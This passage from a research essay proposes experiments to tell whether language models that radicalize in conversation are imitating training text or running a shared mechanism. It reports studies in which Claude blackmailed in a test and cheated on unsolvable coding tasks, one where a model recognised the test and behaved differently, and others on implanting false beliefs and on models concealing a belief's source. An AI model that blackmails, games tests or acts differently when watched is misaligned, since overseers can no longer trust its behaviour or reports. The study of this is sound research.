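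If the shift disappeared in the coastal setting, imitation would look more likely, but the model might not have understood why anyone would fight over a logbook. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. The researchers should therefore check before the test that the model can explain why the insulted crew is angry. A stronger model might also fail to show the effect because it is more capable. Hagendorff and colleagues report that many humanlike reasoning errors in earlier models had largely disappeared from later ones, perhaps because the models had improved and perhaps because the tests had got into their training text. Since small changes of wording can alter a model's answers, the researchers should write dozens of such settings.

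### A factor that popular accounts leave out

A moderating factor makes an effect stronger or weaker. Freedom of choice is an example from research on cognitive dissonance, but it is so well known that a test using it would settle little. A better test would use a factor that researchers have reliably found in people but that popular accounts of radicalization omit, ideally one whose effect a sensible reader would guess wrongly. If that factor changed a model's answers as it changes people's, the model is unlikely to have copied the effect from a description.

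Results suitable for such a test are hard to find. In the 40-country survey by Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, a sense of discrimination had a weaker and less certain link with radical intentions among jihadist prisoners than among the public. The survey appeared in 2026, so this result could not have been in the training text of a model trained earlier. But only 80 prisoners took part, so the difference may be due to chance.

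In other fields, models reproduce the main effects of experiments more often than interactions, in which one factor's effect depends on another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of main effects and 46–63% of interactions. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which tried to replicate 133 findings about the effects of media, simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%).

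One might conclude that models learn the headline result from text and lack the process behind it. But interactions also replicate poorly in people, partly because they require much larger samples. If σ is the spread of answers within a group and N is the total number of participants, split equally between the groups, then

standard error of a main effect = 2σ/√N

standard error of an interaction = 4σ/√N

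An interaction as large as the main effect needs four times as many participants to be estimated with the same precision relative to its size, and an interaction half as large needs sixteen times as many. Many published interactions may be flukes, and a model does not fail the test by not reproducing a fluke. The human finding used in the test should come from a large study that other researchers have repeated.

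Models can also show effects that people do not. Cui and colleagues found that models often gave statistically significant results where the original studies of people had found none. Researchers should therefore add some irrelevant factors to the prompts, such as the persona's birth month. If these change the answers as much as the factor being studied does, the model is probably reacting to anything the prompt mentions.

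### With and without a human role

The targets in the experiment by Seckin and colleagues all played human personas, which may have encouraged imitation. Researchers could test this by running the same conversations with the default assistant, a human persona and an AI with an invented name. A shift that appeared only in the human persona would suggest imitation or a character inferred from text. A shift of similar size in all three would suggest a more general cause.

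Geng and colleagues asked assistants to defend a position in a debate without assigning them personas, and every model changed at least 24% of its stated beliefs. Models evidently do not need a human role to change what they say. But these changes mostly show how easily a model's position shifts, not how extreme it becomes. For example, a model that moved from 80 to 60 on the study's 100-point agreement scale would count as persuaded, although its view had become milder.

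If the default assistant remained stable, the result would be hard to interpret, because post-training may only have hidden the pattern. A shift could also be misleading if the model had stopped acting as the assistant during the conversation. With an open model, researchers could check for this by measuring the model's position on the Assistant Axis at each turn.

### Choices instead of ratings

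A model risks nothing by saying it would fight for a cause, so Geng and colleagues compared models' stated beliefs with the tools the models chose. Another model judged which position each choice reflected.

| Model and type of conversation | Stated beliefs that changed | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
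| Claude Sonnet 4, persuasion | 27.2% | 37.8% |

GPT-5 changed its stated beliefs more often than its choices, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite. Under persuasion, stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Researchers who measured only stated beliefs could therefore conclude that a model had stopped changing while its choices were still shifting.

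Those tools were artificial, and the model gave up nothing by using them. A stricter test would give the model a job, such as repairing a program, and 100 steps to finish it. Each step it used to obstruct a rival group would leave one fewer for the job. If it used 2 steps for obstruction before the conversation and 25 afterwards, and finished less of the repair, its change of view would have affected its actions as well as its answers.

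This would distinguish what a model does from what it says, and it would count against simple recall of a theory. But it would not show whether the model has a shared process or is enacting a character, since a model writing as a zealot would presumably also neglect the repair because zealots in stories neglect their jobs. The model might also behave well because it recognises the scenario as a test.

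### What remains after the context is cleared

Under all five explanations, clearing the whole context returns a model to its starting point. This also follows from Geng and colleagues' definition of a shift, which compares a model's answers after a conversation with its answers in an empty context. A complete reset therefore confirms only that no memory feature has carried text into the new conversation.

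A partial reset is more useful. After a long conversation, researchers could start new ones that contain just one of the following:

- the model's last statement of its view;
- the same statement, attributed to another speaker;
- the arguments the model heard, without its replies;
- unrelated text of the same length.

People who have publicly committed to a view often keep it after forgetting the arguments for it. If a model kept giving extreme answers when shown its own earlier statement, but not when shown the same words from someone else, commitment might affect the model too.

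This can happen even when the model did not write the statement. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 on transcripts that presented another writer's words as Gemma's own earlier replies. The transcripts changed Gemma's internal states in much the same way as a conversation in which it had written the replies itself. The effect apparently depended on whom the transcript identified as the speaker. This could reflect commitment, but it could also reflect an ordinary prediction that a speaker will be consistent.

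### Resistance to counterarguments

Seckin and colleagues suggest challenging targets after they have become more extreme, to see whether they keep their new positions. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a way to do this for false facts. They define the depth of a belief by three properties:

- generality, or whether the model uses the fact in related tasks;
- robustness, or whether the fact survives scrutiny and argument;
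- internal representation, or whether the model's activations treat the fact like something true.

The researchers used several methods to give Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one, they stated the fact in the system prompt, choosing the most convincing of 20 prompts. In another, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents that assumed the fact was true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

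Both prompting and fine-tuning passed the tests of generality. A model that had accepted the cake fact used the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven and factored it into estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs. When another model argued against the false fact for four turns, prompted models often abandoned it, while fine-tuned models mostly defended it. The same happened when models were instructed to set aside what they had been taught and reason from first principles. Fine-tuned beliefs that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were more fragile.

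A view that a model adopts during a conversation exists only in its context, like a fact in a system prompt. It would therefore probably be shallow whichever explanation is right, so strong resistance would be more informative than weak resistance. The comparison is imperfect because Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts. A model that gives up 450°F can fall back on the 350°F it learned in training, but it may have no such settled answer about whether a group deserves revenge.

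The challenge also needs a control in which researchers press the model equally hard on a moderate view, because a sycophantic model will drop any view when a new speaker objects. If the extreme view survived in 60% of conversations and the moderate one in 55%, the result would mostly reflect a general tendency to keep any stated view. Even a large difference could come from the model imitating a character, since zealots in stories rarely give way to a good argument.

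It may help to ask the model where its view came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that when Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Seckin and colleagues asked their targets to explain each answer so they could search the explanations for remarks such as "as a firm supporter of this cause" or references to what the influencer had said.

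But training can remove such signs. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a prompt that stated the fact, and then tested it on new false facts. The share of answers that relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Further training that rewarded the model for not naming its source raised the share again, but they warn that this also made the measure less trustworthy. A model can therefore learn to treat a claim in its prompt as its own knowledge, and a firm answer after a conversation need not come from anything like human conviction. When challenged repeatedly, the retrained models still abandoned the false fact more often than models fine-tuned on that fact.

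### Reading and suppressing a representation

All of these tests infer a process from what a model writes or does, whereas internal tests use its activations. A direct internal test for radicalization would measure whether the same activation pattern appears when a model reads about a convert to an extreme cause and when its own stated views become more extreme.

Researchers could start with stories about converts and similar stories about people who change their minds without becoming extreme, such as drivers who take up cycling. They would subtract the average activations for the second set from those for the first:

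v = (average for converts) − (average for other people who change their minds)

They would then hold a conversation with the model and measure how strongly v was active just before each reply. The timing matters, because a model that has already written something extreme may activate v merely by reading its own words. Finally, they would repeat the conversation while removing v:

h ← h − ⟨h, v⟩v

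The symbols mean the same as in activation capping, but this formula removes v entirely instead of only correcting extreme values. As a control, the researchers would remove an unrelated direction of the same strength. They would also check that the model could still discuss extremism sensibly, since damaging its understanding would stop the shift for a reason irrelevant to the test.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment for radicalization, but a team at Anthropic has done something similar for emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, then derived a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories. The directions were also active when Claude wrote as the assistant. Their strength just before a reply predicted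 the reply's emotional content with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for their strength at the end of the user's message.

The researchers then changed the directions during a blackmail test much like the one with the engineer's affair. The model used blackmail in 22% of runs without intervention, in 72% when they strengthened "desperate" and in none when they suppressed it. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect did not depend simply on whether the emotion was pleasant. They used an early version of the model because the final one recognised the test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

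Strengthening "desperate" also made Claude cheat more on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. In some cases its text showed no sign of desperation, so a reader of the transcript would have missed the cause. Comparing transcripts with Borum's stages could miss causes in the same way, which is a good reason to add internal tests to behavioural ones.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of an emotional state that stayed active throughout a conversation. The directions tracked the emotion relevant to the next few words, although the model could recover a character's mood from earlier text. The same directions also represented the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters with invented names. If convictions work in a similar way, researchers may find a signal that appears only when the disputed subject comes up, rather than a steady one that rises as a model radicalizes.

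Similar evidence exists for personas. The essay on the persona selection model describes a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. The feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, and became more active after fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned. Suppressing it reduced the misalignment. The same year, a team led by Runjin Chen found directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and these directions were involved whether training or a prompt had brought out the trait. Anthropic's researchers add that patterns learned in pretraining may be easier to find than those formed later. If so, the evidence might exaggerate how much models reuse characters from their training text.

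### Beliefs that change sides

An internal test of a model's beliefs can go wrong. Lampinen and colleagues used yes-or-no questions to find a direction in Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers. They then showed the model a conversation in which it made claims about chakras, supposed centres of spiritual energy, and eventually described itself as a god. For questions on that subject, the direction reversed, so false answers now looked true. Gemma's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero, but on general science questions it fell only from 99% to 95%.

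Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains this better than a change of belief does. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the direction changed back and forth as the model took each side. Stories that were clearly fiction had a much weaker effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have made the claims itself. The researchers tested few conversations and did not show that the direction caused Gemma's answers.

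They also found that pushing the activations along a direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. So in the proposed experiment, a "convert" direction might no longer represent converts by the twentieth turn. Researchers would have to check again during the conversation what the direction represents, for example by inserting a new story about a convert and seeing whether the activations along the direction changed.

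Results also depend on the detection method. Slocum and colleagues trained a simple truth detector on general knowledge, and it classified many false facts as true in both prompted and fine-tuned models, even though the prompted models often abandoned those facts when challenged. A stricter detector could identify most of the false facts, including most of the fine-tuned ones. Sutradhar and Roger instead looked for words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the model's intermediate activations. In the original Qwen model, these words appeared when it processed answers that relied on a false fact in its prompt. A similar method could help in studying extreme views, although "mistaken" is harder to define for a value than for a factual claim.

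### Why both explanations fit a shared representation

If the convert direction became active as a model's views shifted, and removing it stopped the shift, imitation would easily explain the result, because a model that copies converts needs some representation of them. But an independent mechanism could also use that representation. A network might learn from ordinary text how commitment makes people defend an opinion, and apply that to any speaker, including its own character. The direction would then be active both for converts in stories and for the assistant, even if no text had described the path to extremism.

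*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes a similar argument about emotions. Human writing contains detailed relations between fear, anger and shame, which a model can learn without having emotions of its own. Because the model uses the relevant activations to predict text, changing them will alter what it writes. Stronger evidence would be internal structure that follows the model's own history and that the human concepts it has learned cannot fully explain.

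Claude's "desperate" direction became active during a programming session when Claude noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. Claude was responding to its own situation, but it could have applied a human pattern from its training text to a new kind of shortage, since people in books also grow desperate when they run out of time or money.

Sofroniew and colleagues object to dismissing such representations as "just" character simulation, because an assistant does its work by enacting a character and these representations affect what it does. They are right that simulation can have real consequences, but that does not show where the pattern came from.

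The internal test is more informative if a model keeps becoming more extreme after researchers remove its representation of converts. Imitation of converts would then be an unlikely cause, provided they had removed all of the representation. If the shift stopped, they would need a retraining experiment to learn whether the representation could form without descriptions of radicalization.

### How far a result should move an opinion

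A calculation shows why researchers should prefer undocumented effects to famous ones. All the probabilities in it are invented. Suppose imitation and an independent mechanism are equally likely at first. A model then goes through the stages in a textbook, which happens with probability 0.9 under imitation and 0.8 under an independent mechanism:

P(imitation | textbook match) = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

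The match has barely changed anything. Now suppose that the model instead shows an effect that researchers have found in people but that its training text does not describe. This happens with probability 0.1 under imitation, by luck or by inference from other text, and 0.6 under an independent mechanism:

P(imitation | undocumented effect) = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 14%

If the model did not show the effect, the probability of imitation would rise to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%.

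These figures assume that the human finding is real, and doubt about it weakens the test whichever result it gives. If the finding has only an even chance of being real, and a model with an independent mechanism would show a false finding 10% of the time, the 0.6 falls to 0.35. Observing the effect then lowers the probability of imitation to 22% instead of 14%, and not observing it raises the probability to only 58%.

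Several undocumented effects would be much stronger evidence than one, but only if they were independent. Ten rewordings of the same scenario are closer to one test than to ten, because whatever misleads the researchers in one version will probably mislead them in the others.

### Whether imitation and mechanism are alternatives

One could object that the comparison rests on a false choice, because something in the network has to produce the copy, which makes imitation a mechanism too. People also learn scripts, and Klausen's jihadists passed through some stages in order partly because their movement required it. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character*, the philosopher Boisseau went further in 2024 and argued that language models do not strictly imitate at all, because an imitator needs behaviour of its own from which the imitation departs.

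Much of this is correct. No experiment could show that a model imitates *instead of* having a mechanism, and even if a model were found to follow a script, that alone would not make it unlike people. Boisseau's point is also a reason not to picture a hidden self that only pretends to be radical, but the contamination explanation is about what causes the model's behaviour and doesn't depend on the model pretending.

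The objection leaves open whether a model would still produce the pattern if its training text had not described it. That question does not depend on what we call the process inside the network, and the answer can be a matter of degree. Without the descriptions, a model might become just as extreme but not in Borum's order, or it might follow that order but take longer to reach the end.
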